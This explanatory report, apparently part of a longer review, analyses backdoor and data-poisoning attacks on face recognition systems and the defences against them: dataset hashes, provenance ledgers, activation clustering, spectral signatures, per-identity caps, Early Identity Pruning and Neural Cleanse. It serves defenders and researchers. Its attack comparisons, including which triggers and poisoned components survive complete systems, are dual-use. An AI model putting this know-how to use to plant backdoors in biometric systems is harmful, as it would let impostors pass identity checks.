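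Le Roux and colleagues simulated 20 complete systems and attacked each through one component at a time. In 16 of them, the most successful attack used the detector. The outcome often depended on the antispoofer, which stopped about four in five faces with a small patch.

### Fake faces and shifted landmarks

An attacker can corrupt either the box that a detector draws around a face or the landmarks. The camera test with printed squares described earlier was a fake-face attack, in which the detector reports a face where there is only a pattern. Le Roux and colleagues pasted a square pattern at a random place in 5% or 10% of the training pictures. They labeled each pattern as a face, with a box around the square and five evenly spaced landmarks inside it. The altered detectors reported the pattern as a face with a success rate of up to 99.3%. They still scored between 98.2% and 98.7% on real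 faces, compared with 97.8% and 99.0% for the two clean detectors, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

The other attack leaves the box in place and moves the landmarks. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it first. The attacker adds a trigger to faces in the training pictures and replaces their landmarks with rotated ones. The stated rotation is 30°, but the formula in the system study's appendix uses 0.3, which would be about 17° if the value is in radians.

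Suppose a person's eyes are level and 100 pixels apart. If the attack rotates the detector's landmarks by 30°, the detector reports one eye 50 pixels higher than the other. The alignment step then turns the picture by 30° to make the reported eyes level, which tilts the real face. When tested in isolation, the attack placed the landmarks closer to the false positions than to the true ones for up to 99.6% of faces.

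A tilted face can cause false matches because the extractor has learned to separate people in aligned pictures. Its embeddings of tilted faces may lie close together. Results for the IRSE50 extractor fit this explanation. With a faint wave over both faces, it matched 21% of pairs of different people when alignment was normal and 97% when the wave also triggered a landmark shift. The 21% figure comes from spoofed faces (faces shown on paper or a screen) and the 97% figure from live ones, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

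A backdoor that works well when one component is tested alone may fail in a complete system. When the researchers tested one detector alone, a backdoor triggered by a fainter wave moved the landmarks for 87.3% of faces. In a complete system with the IRSE50 extractor, the same backdoor shifted the landmarks only slightly and led to a false match in 0.6% of attempts.

### Portraits that pass as live

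Le Roux and colleagues planted backdoors in antispoofers by adding a trigger to spoofed faces and relabeling them from "spoof" to "live", at a poison rate of 10%. When tested alone, the antispoofers accepted 99.9% to 100% of spoofed faces with the trigger as live. The table compares this with the average results in complete systems, where the trigger is already on the face when the detector processes the picture.

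| Trigger | Accepted with trigger, antispoofer alone | Accepted without trigger, complete system | Accepted with trigger, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random colours | 99.9–100% | 16.3% | 57.2% |
| Glasses | 100% | 26.7% | 77.4% |
| Wave | 100% | 12.4% | 94.1% |
| Optimised patch | 100% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

The optimised patch almost stopped working. The researchers had computed its pixels to produce the strongest possible response from one chosen neuron, so its effect depended on fine detail. In a complete system, the alignment step rotates and rescales the face, which mixes neighbouring pixels, and Le Roux and colleagues suspect that this destroys the pattern. Their explanation fits the other results. The patch of random colours, which also has fine detail, lost much of its effect, while the larger shapes of the glasses and the wave survived better.

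Some of these backdoors reduced ordinary accuracy. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, one of the two antispoofer designs, fell from 94.6% to 84.3% with the glasses backdoor and to 90.5% with the patch. The other, AENet, stayed within about one percentage point of its clean accuracy.

The most obvious way to use such a backdoor is to hold up a portrait of the victim with the trigger on it. The attacker needs no accomplice and no false match, because the extractor only has to recognise the victim. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure this attack. Their system test counted matches between different people who both carried the trigger, and the patch backdoor succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts. That figure greatly understates the danger, because the antispoofers accepted 57.2% of spoofed faces with the patch, and a clean extractor would probably match most of these portraits with the victim's entry.

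An attacker can also poison an antispoofer without false labels. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) uses one picture of a face on a screen as the trigger. A neural network embeds features of this picture in photographs of live people, with little visible change. The altered photographs replace some of the live ones in the training data and keep the correct label "live". The attack succeeds if the antispoofer later accepts the trigger picture as a live face.

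The researchers tested two antispoofer designs, STDN and PatchNet, on two public video collections: SiW, with 165 people, and OULU-NPU, with 55. They always took the trigger picture from the collection they were not using for training. On SiW, their attack reached 100% success against STDN with 50% of the live images replaced, and against PatchNet with 60% replaced. On OULU-NPU, it reached only 43.3% against PatchNet, even with 80% replaced. An older method of altering the pictures reached 40.0% in another OULU-NPU test with 60% replaced.

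In tests by Iwamatsu and colleagues, the STDN attack raised the average error from 12.7% to 19.1%, although they write that it left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. A developer with a clean model for comparison would notice the increase. Their claim holds better for PatchNet on SiW, where the error fell from 2.6% to 2.0%.

These poison rates are much higher than the 10% that was enough with false labels. An attacker could replace half of a shared collection's live images by repacking and re-uploading the whole collection, but not by contributing a few recordings. The study tests only the antispoofer, so it does not show how often the chosen picture would get through a complete system.

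### From one network to the complete system

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 systems. They tested 15 attack scenarios, which differed in the component attacked and the trigger. Most tests used 2,048 images of live faces, and the antispoofer tests used as many spoofed ones. They calculated the survival rate as

$$\text{survival rate}=p_{\text{detector}}\times p_{\text{antispoofer}}\times p_{\text{match}}$$

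The first factor measures how reliably the detector finds triggered faces. The second is the share of triggered faces that the antispoofer accepts as live, and the third is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the matcher accepts. The product is only approximately a probability because the first factor is average precision, a standard detection score that also takes false alarms into account.

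Two attacks on the same system show how the factors work. The system had a MobileNetV1 detector, an AENet antispoofer and a MobileFaceNet extractor. For a shifted-landmark attack with a wave as the trigger, the survival rate was

$$97.4\%\times97.6\%\times98.3\%=93.4\%$$

For an extractor poisoned with a small patch, it was

$$99.0\%\times20.5\%\times97.8\%=19.8\%$$

The extractor backdoor worked on almost all the faces that reached it, but four in five faces never reached it. Without an antispoofer, the same attack would have a survival rate of 96.8% (99.0% × 97.8%).

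The formula counts the detector and antispoofer only once, although the accomplice and the impostor may both have to pass them, so the survival rate is best read as the impostor's chance once the accomplice has enrolled. If enrolment uses the same checks, an accomplice wearing the patch would pass in 99.0% × 20.5%, or 20.3%, of attempts. The accomplice would need about five tries on average if the attempts are independent, which could attract attention at a supervised enrolment desk.

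The next table compares the two antispoofers in systems with the same ResNet50 detector and MobileFaceNet extractor. The wave and the patches were opaque or semi-transparent patterns added to image files. The extractor attacks used false labels.

| Backdoored component | Trigger | Survival rate with AENet | Survival rate with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 90.6% | 1.4% |
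| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 27.8% | 0.8% |
| Detector, fake face | Wave pattern | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| Detector, fake face | Square of random colours | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Antispoofer | Wave | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 51.5% | 40.8% |
| Extractor | Wave | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| Extractor | Patch | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| None | Wave (calculated) | about 71% | about 61% |

Across all 20 systems, the shifted-landmark attack with the wave pattern had a survival rate of 82% to 94% with AENet, among the highest of any attack, but only 0.7% to 1.6% with MobileNetV2, which rejected nearly all the misaligned faces. The fake-face attack with the same pattern was more dependable, with a survival rate of 68% to 84% in every system. An attacker who doesn't know which antispoofer a customer uses would have good reason to prefer the fake-face attack.

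The last row estimates the attack's success rate on a system with no backdoor. It is the product of the rates at which the clean networks accepted faces covered by the wave, although the matching rate comes from spoofed faces. With AENet, the wave would succeed about 71% of the time because it makes different people look alike to a clean extractor. Poisoning the extractor raises this by only about six percentage points. With MobileNetV2, the landmark backdoor lowers the wave's success rate from an estimated 61% to 1.4%.

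The wave is also hard to use in front of a camera because it has to cover the whole face evenly, so it is more relevant to services that accept uploaded pictures. A fake-face pattern doesn't have this problem because an attacker can print it.

### Why patches fail at the antispoofer

AENet accepted 96.0% of ordinary live faces but only 20.5% of those with the small patch. It learned to detect signs of paper and screens, and a pasted square with sharp edges and an unnatural texture may resemble them. The wave has no such edges, and AENet accepted 79.4% of live faces covered by it. The acceptance rate for live faces with a large coloured mask was about as low as for those with the patch.

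A real object may pass an antispoofer more easily than a pasted patch. The sticky note from the previous section had a survival rate of about 70% on the same day, in a system with the same three network designs as in the 19.8% result. A hand-held note has the same lighting as the face and none of the hard edges of digital editing. The comparison is loose because the trigger and the test conditions were different.

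The 96.0% is the share of live faces that AENet accepts without the patch, although the appendix labels it a false rejection rate. That label would mean AENet rejected almost every live face, which cannot be right because its accuracy was 95.3% when tested alone. An earlier version of the paper gives the same numbers as acceptance rates, and the entries for spoofed faces are low, as acceptance rates should be. The patch therefore lowers the acceptance of live faces from 96.0% to 20.5%, whereas the label would imply a rise from 4% to 20.5%. The mislabelling does not affect the survival rates, which use only the results for triggered faces.

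Read correctly, the column also shows that MobileNetV2's strictness affects legitimate users. With the MobileNetV1 detector, MobileNetV2 rejected 14.6% of ordinary live faces, compared with 4.0% for AENet. An operator who chose MobileNetV2 to protect against shifted landmarks would turn away about one legitimate user in seven.

The extractor column beside it has the same heading, but its values are false match rates on clean faces. The collapsed extractor mentioned earlier has a rate above 99%. The rates for working extractors show how loose the matching thresholds were. With one of the detectors, the clean IRSE50 extractor matched 0.7% of pairs of different people, and RobFaceNet matched 14.0%. An access gate would need a far lower rate.

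The loose thresholds probably inflate some of the survival rates. In the shifted-landmark attack with a patch, for example, IRSE50 matched 34.9% of triggered pairs and RobFaceNet matched 91.2%. A stricter threshold should matter less for the fake-face attack, where the model compares two pictures of the same pattern.

### One backdoor, two simple antispoofers and an accomplice

Le Roux and colleagues did not put backdoors in two components at once. An attacker who planted the same patch trigger in both the antispoofer and the extractor could get past the antispoofer, the main obstacle in the 19.8% example. If the antispoofer accepted every triggered face, the survival rate would be 96.8%. In practice, alignment would weaken the patch's effect somewhat, as it did in the antispoofer tests.

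The researchers left this case out partly because it would have multiplied the number of experiments, and partly because they assume that the networks come from different suppliers, so an attacker would have to compromise several suppliers. This assumption is not always realistic. InsightFace's buffalo_l package, for example, contains detectors and extractors, and anyone who re-uploads it could alter both. Such an attacker would still have to get past an antispoofer from another source.

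Both antispoofers in the study are simple classifiers that choose between "live" and "spoof". Le Roux and colleagues call this their main limitation and note that more advanced designs may behave differently. Changing only the antispoofer moved the same attack's survival rate from 90.6% to 1.4%, so results from these two designs are weak evidence of how another would perform.

Most of these attacks require an accomplice to enroll with the trigger, which limits them more than the survival rates suggest. Without that enrollment, even a 93.4% survival rate is useless to an impostor. The exception is the backdoored antispoofer, where a portrait of a normally enrolled victim should be enough.

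### Adding an image-quality check

Some systems include a network that rejects blurred, dark or partly covered faces. In a preliminary test of three extractor backdoors, Le Roux and colleagues placed one between the detector and the antispoofer. The network accepted 90.3% of faces with the small patch, 79.1% with a mask pattern and 70.2% with the wave. It was a weak barrier, presumably because a face with a trigger can still be sharp and well lit.

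The survival rates in this test were 51.3% for the patch, 45.1% for the mask and 29.8% for the wave. The patch's rate was only 19.8% without the quality check, yet an additional filter cannot let more of the same pictures through. The difference comes from the antispoofer, which accepted 59.4% of the patched faces that reached it, compared with 20.5% before. Even if the quality check had removed only faces that the antispoofer would have rejected anyway, the antispoofer's acceptance rate could have risen to at most 20.5 ÷ 0.903, or 22.7%. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the pictures or the settings, so comparing them cannot show how much a quality check would reduce the survival rate.

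### FIBA, a mask that needs no backdoor

The wearable mask mentioned in the first section works like an All-to-One trigger even on a clean extractor. It uses FIBA, a method another team published in 2024. Le Roux and colleagues computed their pattern using four clean extractors that were not among those under attack. When they tested it on their own five clean extractors, at least 99.7% of pairs of different live people matched. In complete systems the average survival rate was 24.3%, because the antispoofers accepted only about a quarter of the masked faces. Poisoning the extractor did not raise this rate, which averaged 19.7% for a backdoor with the small patch and 21.7% for one with a mask of the same shape.

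A backdoor still has the practical advantage that the attacker can choose a small or ordinary trigger, such as a sticky note or a pair of sunglasses, which a guard is less likely to question than a colourful printed mask. FIBA's advantage is that it needs no access to the training data or the models.

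## Can checks on the training data find or prevent poisoning?

Developers who download the training images can block split-view poisoning by comparing each file with a fingerprint that the dataset's maintainer recorded earlier. Images that an attacker altered before the fingerprint was recorded are much harder to find. The two best-known inspection methods work well on small datasets with digital triggers, but they found only about half of the poisoned photos in a test with real sunglasses, tattoos and bandanas as triggers. Limiting the number of images per person and dropping the people whom the network learns fastest are simpler measures that may suit face extractors better, but the evidence for both comes from a single study.

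### Fingerprints for image files

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers compute the hash of each picture when they collect it and publish the hash beside the picture's web address. The download script then hashes each file it downloads and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Someone who buys an expired domain could still remove pictures from the dataset but could no longer replace them.

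The check also rejects images with harmless changes, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and tried to download the images again from the same 3.3 million addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million addresses still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of these images matched the original hash. A strict check would have thrown away 62% of the images still online, presumably almost all of them harmless.

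A perceptual hash avoids this loss because pictures that look alike get the same or similar values. However, an attacker can make a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a meaningful defence. Even if the attacker doesn't try to match the hash, a trigger as small as Le Roux and colleagues' patch might go undetected because the hash is designed to ignore small differences.

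Hashes protect users only if the download script checks them, and most of the popular scripts for FaceScrub and PubFig don't. Neither dataset has an official script. One third-party script for FaceScrub checks hashes by default, but only one for PubFig can check them, and the user has to run a separate program after the download. VGG Face has no hashes. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the affected datasets, six collections added SHA-256 hashes, but all six are general sets of captioned images, not face datasets.

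A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. If an attacker had already replaced the picture by then, the poisoned version will pass the check. Some of the domains in COYO-700M had expired before the dataset's release, so hashes computed on release day would have come too late for pictures on those domains. Anyone who wanted to add hashes to VGG Face today would need to compute them from a trustworthy old copy. If they hashed the pictures now at the listed addresses, any that had already been replaced would pass the check.

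### Records of who changed what

Most current face datasets circulate as packed files, and a developer needs to know who has handled them. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends recording the data's origin and every later change in a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. The creator signs the original dataset, and whoever revises it signs the new version. If someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the result becomes a new entry with a note of the change.

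MS1MV3 has passed from Microsoft through other researchers to private uploaders. If there were a signed list of image hashes from each step, a developer who found a suspicious face could look up where it had entered the collection. The developer could also easily check a converted copy against the list, provided that whoever converted it had repacked the images without re-encoding them. Nobody can reliably recreate these records later, especially for a dataset that its publisher has withdrawn.

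Signing a dataset, like signing a model, doesn't protect users if the signer is dishonest. Carlini and colleagues' hash check likewise works only if the maintainer is trustworthy and the published list is correct. They suggest public logs, like those for website security certificates, so that someone who hijacked a maintainer's account could not quietly give different lists to different users. A log would expose the discrepancy, but not an altered face that was in every copy from the start.

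### Activation clustering

To find such a face, developers have to inspect the images themselves, and several methods use a trained network to help. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) is based on the idea that a poisoned network can give two pictures the same name for different reasons. For example, it recognises Anna by her face but labels Ben as Anna because of a patch, so the numbers inside the network should differ for the two pictures.

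The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. The developer then runs each training image through the network again and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers that the final layer uses to choose a name. Independent component analysis, a statistical method, compresses these activations into fewer numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the images under each name into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its images and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

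K-means always returns two clusters, even when all the images are clean. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned:

- **Relative size.** Clean images tend to split into two clusters of similar size. If the developer assumes that an attacker has poisoned at most 20% of the images under any name, a cluster with less than 20% of them is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. Distances of 2 and 8 give 0.75, a clear separation, while 5 and 6 give 0.17. In the paper's experiments, an average between 0.10 and 0.15 was a reasonable boundary between clean and poisoned.
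- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. Let *l* be the number that still get their given label and *p* the number that get the most common other label. If *l*/*p* is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers recommend showing the user a mosaic of each cluster. In one mosaic, the pictures labelled as speed limits were plainly stop signs with sticky notes on them.

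Later work found weaker separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that poisoned and clean images are hard to separate by clustering when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for clean image sets overlapped with those for sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher. This was an unusually hard test because the networks' weaknesses came from ordinary training, not from poisoned data.

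Face datasets also have far more names than these experiments did. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of the 85,000 people in MS1MV2, reviewers would have to check about 58,000 pictures of 850 people.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also begin with a network trained on the suspect data, but give each image a score instead of dividing the images into clusters. For each label, they take the network's internal representation *r* of every image and subtract the average r̄. They then find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. The score of image *i* is

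$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer estimates the largest number of images they expect to be poisoned, removes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest scores, and trains a network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Of the 100 images labeled Anna, 90 are clean and lie at (0, 1) or (0, −1), and ten are poisoned and lie at (10, 1) or (10, −1), with each group split evenly between its two points. The average is (1, 0). The variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so *v* points along the first axis. Every clean image is 1 away from the average in that direction and scores 1, while every poisoned image is 9 away and scores 81. If we remove the 15 highest-scoring images, we lose all ten poisoned images and five clean ones.

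The method is certain to work only if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of poisoned images under the label, which must be less than half, and let σ² be the highest variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that this kind of cut separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if the group averages μ satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

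When the share of poison, ε, is 25%, the averages must be 4.9σ apart, and at 5% they must be 11σ apart. The guarantee therefore requires a more distinctive trigger when the share of poison is smaller, although the method may still work when this condition isn't met.

The method did well on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. In one attack with birds as the target class, the trigger worked in 89.8% of attempts after the researchers added 500 poisoned images. The method removed all but seven of these, and the attack's success rate on the retrained network was 1.5%, compared with 1.2% on a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, the method missed 57, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

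The method also worked when a class contained varied images. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with pictures of cars, and the method removed every poisoned image in the published tests. This is encouraging for face data, where one person may appear with and without a beard or at very different ages.

### Real sunglasses and tattoos

Wenger and colleagues ran both methods on their networks with wearable triggers, using the inventors' published code. They left out the earrings, which had failed as a trigger. They poisoned a quarter of the training images, and the table shows averages over ten target people. The last column gives the correlation between the activations for clean and poisoned photos in the last fully connected layer of a VGG16 network.

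| Object | Poisoned photos found by activation clustering | Poisoned photos found by spectral signatures | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 43% | 44% | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 47% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Tattoo, outline | 54% | 43% | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 48% | 44% | 0.74 |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 42% | 45% | 0.48 |

Activation clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photos, so it did worse than guessing. Flagging 60% of all photos at random would have found about 60% of the poisoned ones. After Wenger and colleagues removed the photos that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the networks, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. This is not surprising, because about 80 of the roughly 140 poisoned photos would have remained, making up at least 16% of the training data. Wenger and colleagues had found that 15% to 25%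 was enough for the attack to work with most of these objects.

They attribute the failures to the use of real objects as triggers. Both methods assume that poisoned images produce different activity in the network from clean ones. Real objects may resemble things the network has already learned from ordinary photos, so the activity overlaps, as the correlations indicate. But the correlations do not explain the differences between objects. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation and should have been the easiest to find, yet spectral signatures found no more of them than of the white tape.

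The makeup of the dataset probably contributed too. It had about 43 clean training photos of each volunteer, and the roughly 140 poisoned photos all carried the target's name. About 77% of the photos under that name were poisoned, whereas both methods assume that the attacker has altered less than half. In the two-number example above, if 90 images were poisoned and ten were clean, the clean images would get the score of 81 and the developer would delete the genuine pictures of Anna. A rule that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned would also flag the clean images, which could explain why activation clustering did worse than chance.

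The same problem would arise in a large face dataset. At 0.05%, the lowest poison rate that worked for Le Roux and colleagues, the target's name would have 2,900 poisoned pictures and an average of 68 genuine ones. Chen and colleagues' mosaics could still help because they do not depend on which cluster is larger. A reviewer would see one woman in one mosaic and thousands of different people with the same patch in the other.

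The reclassification test would also need adjusting. It relies on the poisoned images coming mainly from one other class, but these 2,900 could show almost as many different people, so *p* might be only two or three. If the same cluster contained ten of Anna's genuine photos, *l*/*p* would be well above 1 and the test would pass the cluster as clean. Comparing *l* with the total number of images that get any other name would avoid this error.

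### Ordinary cleaning

Makers of face datasets commonly filter out accidental labelling mistakes by computing an embedding for every picture under a name, averaging the embeddings and discarding the pictures whose embeddings are far from the average. Whether this would also remove poisoned pictures depends largely on the model that computes the embeddings.

An extractor with no backdoor places a picture of Ben with a patch far from Anna's centre, even if the picture is labelled as Anna. In the example from the section on poison rates, his embedding was 80° from her centre and a genuine photo of her was 30° away, so a cut-off between the two would remove his picture like any other mislabelled image. An extractor trained on the same poisoned data has learned to place faces with the patch near Anna's centre, so Ben's picture would pass.

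The developer therefore needs an extractor trained on images from a different source, which can be hard to find. MS1MV2, MS1MV3 and Glint360K all derive from MS-Celeb-1M, so an extractor trained on one of them may have learned from the same altered pictures it is supposed to detect in another.

Cleaning by distance would do little against clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned pictures show the person named in their labels. It might remove some by accident if the attacker chose unusual photos to strengthen the attack, as in *Wicked Oddities*.

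Direct evidence is lacking on whether checks on the training data catch poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues added their poisoned images to a version of MS1MV2 that others had already cleaned, so their results do not show what cleaning would have caught. The closest test is by Tran and colleagues, who found that the lengths of the representation vectors overlapped substantially for clean and poisoned images. But a vector's length is not the same as its distance from the average, and they had trained their network on the poisoned data. Cleaning with an independent extractor is still worthwhile because it needs few resources, also removes ordinary errors and should catch many false labels.

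### A limit on pictures per person

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on large datasets with many people and capping the number of images per person. In their experiments, poisoning under a single false name worked at 0.05% of the dataset and failed at 0.01%. If the cap keeps every name's share of the dataset below that range, the simplest form of the attack should fail.

The average share per person is 1 divided by the number of people in the dataset, so the limit is much easier to apply to some datasets than to others. The table compares this average share with the two poison rates.

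| Dataset | People | Average images per person | Average share per person | 0.01% of the dataset | 0.05% of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace42M | 2 million | 21 | 0.00005% | 4,200 images | 21,000 images |
| Glint360K | 360,000 | 47 | 0.0003% | 1,700 images | 8,500 images |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 68 | 0.0012% | 580 images | 2,900 images |
| VGG Face | 2,600 | 1,000 | 0.038% | 260 images | 1,300 images |
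| FaceScrub | 530 | 189 | 0.19% | 10 images | 50 images |

A 0.05% poison rate in MS1MV2 requires 2,900 images, 43 times the average for one person. A limit of 500 images per name would leave most people's pictures untouched and keep every name below 580, a number of poisoned images with which the attack failed. Even without a limit, a developer who sorted the names by number of images would find the poisoned one near the top.

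The limit does not work for VGG Face. An average person there has 0.038% of the images, which is in the untested range between 0.01% and 0.05%. That is 1,000 images, which is also between the 580 that were too few for MobileFaceNet and the 2,900 that were enough. An attacker who controlled all the pictures of one person might therefore succeed without giving that person an unusual number of images, and a limit low enough to prevent this would discard most of the dataset. In FaceScrub, the average person's share is nearly four times the poison rate that worked.

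Nobody has tested a limit per person as a defence. The 0.05% threshold may not hold for other systems, and the limit misses poisoned images that are labelled with many different names.

### Dropping the people learned fastest

Le Roux and colleagues also designed and tested Early Identity Pruning, a defence that works during training. It relies on the fact that triggered faces typically begin to match before ordinary ones when an extractor is trained from scratch.

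During training, the program counts how often the extractor's final layer identifies each person correctly. Every 500 batches, it removes the person with the highest accuracy from the dataset and resets the counts. Once it has removed ten people, training continues normally. The published pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy instead, which contradicts the explanation in the text and must be a misprint. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would remove the wrong people.

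The tenth removal comes at batch 5,000. With 1,024 images per batch, that is still within the first of the 120 passes through MS1MV2 that Le Roux and colleagues used to train their clean extractors. This takes very little compute, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures require a fully trained network before the inspection and usually a second one afterwards.

In tests with five extractor architectures, the program removed the poisoned identity early, and the attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000. The finished extractors performed about as well as normally trained ones. The program also removed nine identities that were not poisoned, a negligible loss out of 85,000.

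The defence assumes that the attacker put the poisoned images under one name, or at most a few. If the images carry many different names, no single name should stand out, and clean-label poisoning may not produce a name that the network learns unusually fast. The defence probably also requires training from scratch, because an extractor that already recognises most of the people in the dataset would name many of them correctly from the beginning, which could hide the poisoned name. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded extractor therefore cannot count on this defence.

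The size of the poisoned group may also matter. Between two removals, the network sees 512,000 images, including about six of the average person. At a poison rate of 5%, about 25,600 of those images would be poisoned, so the network would learn the target's name quickly just because the name appeared so often. A limit on images per person would catch such an attack more easily. Early Identity Pruning would be more valuable in a dataset like VGG Face, where a poisoned name need not have an unusually large number of images, but Le Roux and colleagues did not test it there.

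### Official guidance and law

The joint guidance from NSA and its partners is advisory and intended mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies ask organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material, as far as possible, before taking it in, and to sign it then so that later tampering is detectable. They advise organisations that use someone else's pretrained model to get assurances about its training data and to be cautious if the developer cannot give any. They also suggest requiring a formal certificate that datasets and models are free from known compromised data.

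A supplier could honestly certify that its data has no known poisoning without inspecting a single picture, because there is no confirmed case of a poisoned public face dataset. A buyer would learn more by asking which checks the supplier ran and which feature extractor it used.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it will be binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components, so the duty extends to downloaded extractors. Article 10 adds data governance rules covering how providers collected their data and where it came from. Neither article prescribes specific methods, such as hashes or a limit on images per person.

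These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, such as searching for people on a watch list with street cameras. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so that entry would generally not cover a phone's face unlock or a simple access gate.

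## Can a finished model be tested for a backdoor?

A developer can test a downloaded model for several kinds of backdoor, but no test can show that it has none. Most of the tests need a classifier with a fixed list of people, but a border gate uses an open-set extractor.

### What accuracy tests miss

Accuracy is a poor test for a backdoor because a successful backdoor hardly changes it. Raj and colleagues trained 50 closed-set networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. On average, these networks recognised 98.3% of ordinary faces, compared with 97.9% for a clean network of the same design. Zehavi and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell by less than 0.05% after weight surgery, which is fewer than three extra errors on the 6,000 standard test pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild.

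NIST runs the best-known official test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on large collections of visa, border and police photographs that the developers cannot see, then publishes false match and false non-match rates. Keeping the photographs secret stops developers from tuning their software to the test, but the photographs can reveal a backdoor only if they happen to contain its trigger. For a One-to-One backdoor, the chosen impostor would have to be in the collection and be wearing the trigger. A person whom a backdoor hides from recognition might be there by chance, but a few extra errors among millions of comparisons would not stand out. The results also apply only to the software the developer submitted, not to a copy somebody else altered and uploaded.

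Tests designed to find backdoors need other kinds of access. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* compares the requirements of several methods, and the table below draws partly on that comparison.

| Test | What the tester needs besides the model | Access to weights | Tried on open-set extractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Clean face photographs | Yes | No |
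| Accessory search | Clean face photographs and pictures of accessories | Yes | No |
| Anomaly detection | Clean training data and clean models for comparison | Yes | No |
| Model pairing | A second model and about 13,000 unlabelled face photographs | No | Yes |
| Rank test | Nothing | Last layer only | Yes |
| Weight statistics | Many example models, both clean and backdoored | Yes | No |

A company that uses a face recognition service over the internet cannot see the model's weights. It could use only one of these tests, model pairing, and only if the service returns embeddings.

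### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues published the best-known test, *Neural Cleanse*, in 2019. It relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network identify everybody as Anna would require changing many pixels, but a small patch is enough if Anna is the target of a backdoor.

For each person *t* on the network's list, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the network *f* identify everyone as *t*. It does this by adjusting a mask *m* and a pattern Δ to solve

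$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the network identifies the patched photographs *x* as person *t*. The second term, weighted by λ, increases with the area that the mask covers. The result for each person is a mask size *L*ₜ, and the method then checks whether any of these sizes is unusually small:

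$$\text{score}_t=\frac{|L_t-\operatorname{median}(L)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A score above 2 for an unusually small mask counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a network recognises seven people, and the smallest masks cover 30, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The 30-pixel mask gets a score of 70 ÷ 14.8, or 4.7, so the method flags the network. If the attacker had used a larger trigger that needed a 75-pixel mask, the score would be only 1.7, and the method would miss the backdoor.

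Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ten backdoored networks for each of the six worn triggers that they had found effective. It detected 10 of the 60 backdoors: six with dot stickers, three with white tape and one with sunglasses. It detected none with the bandana or either tattoo.

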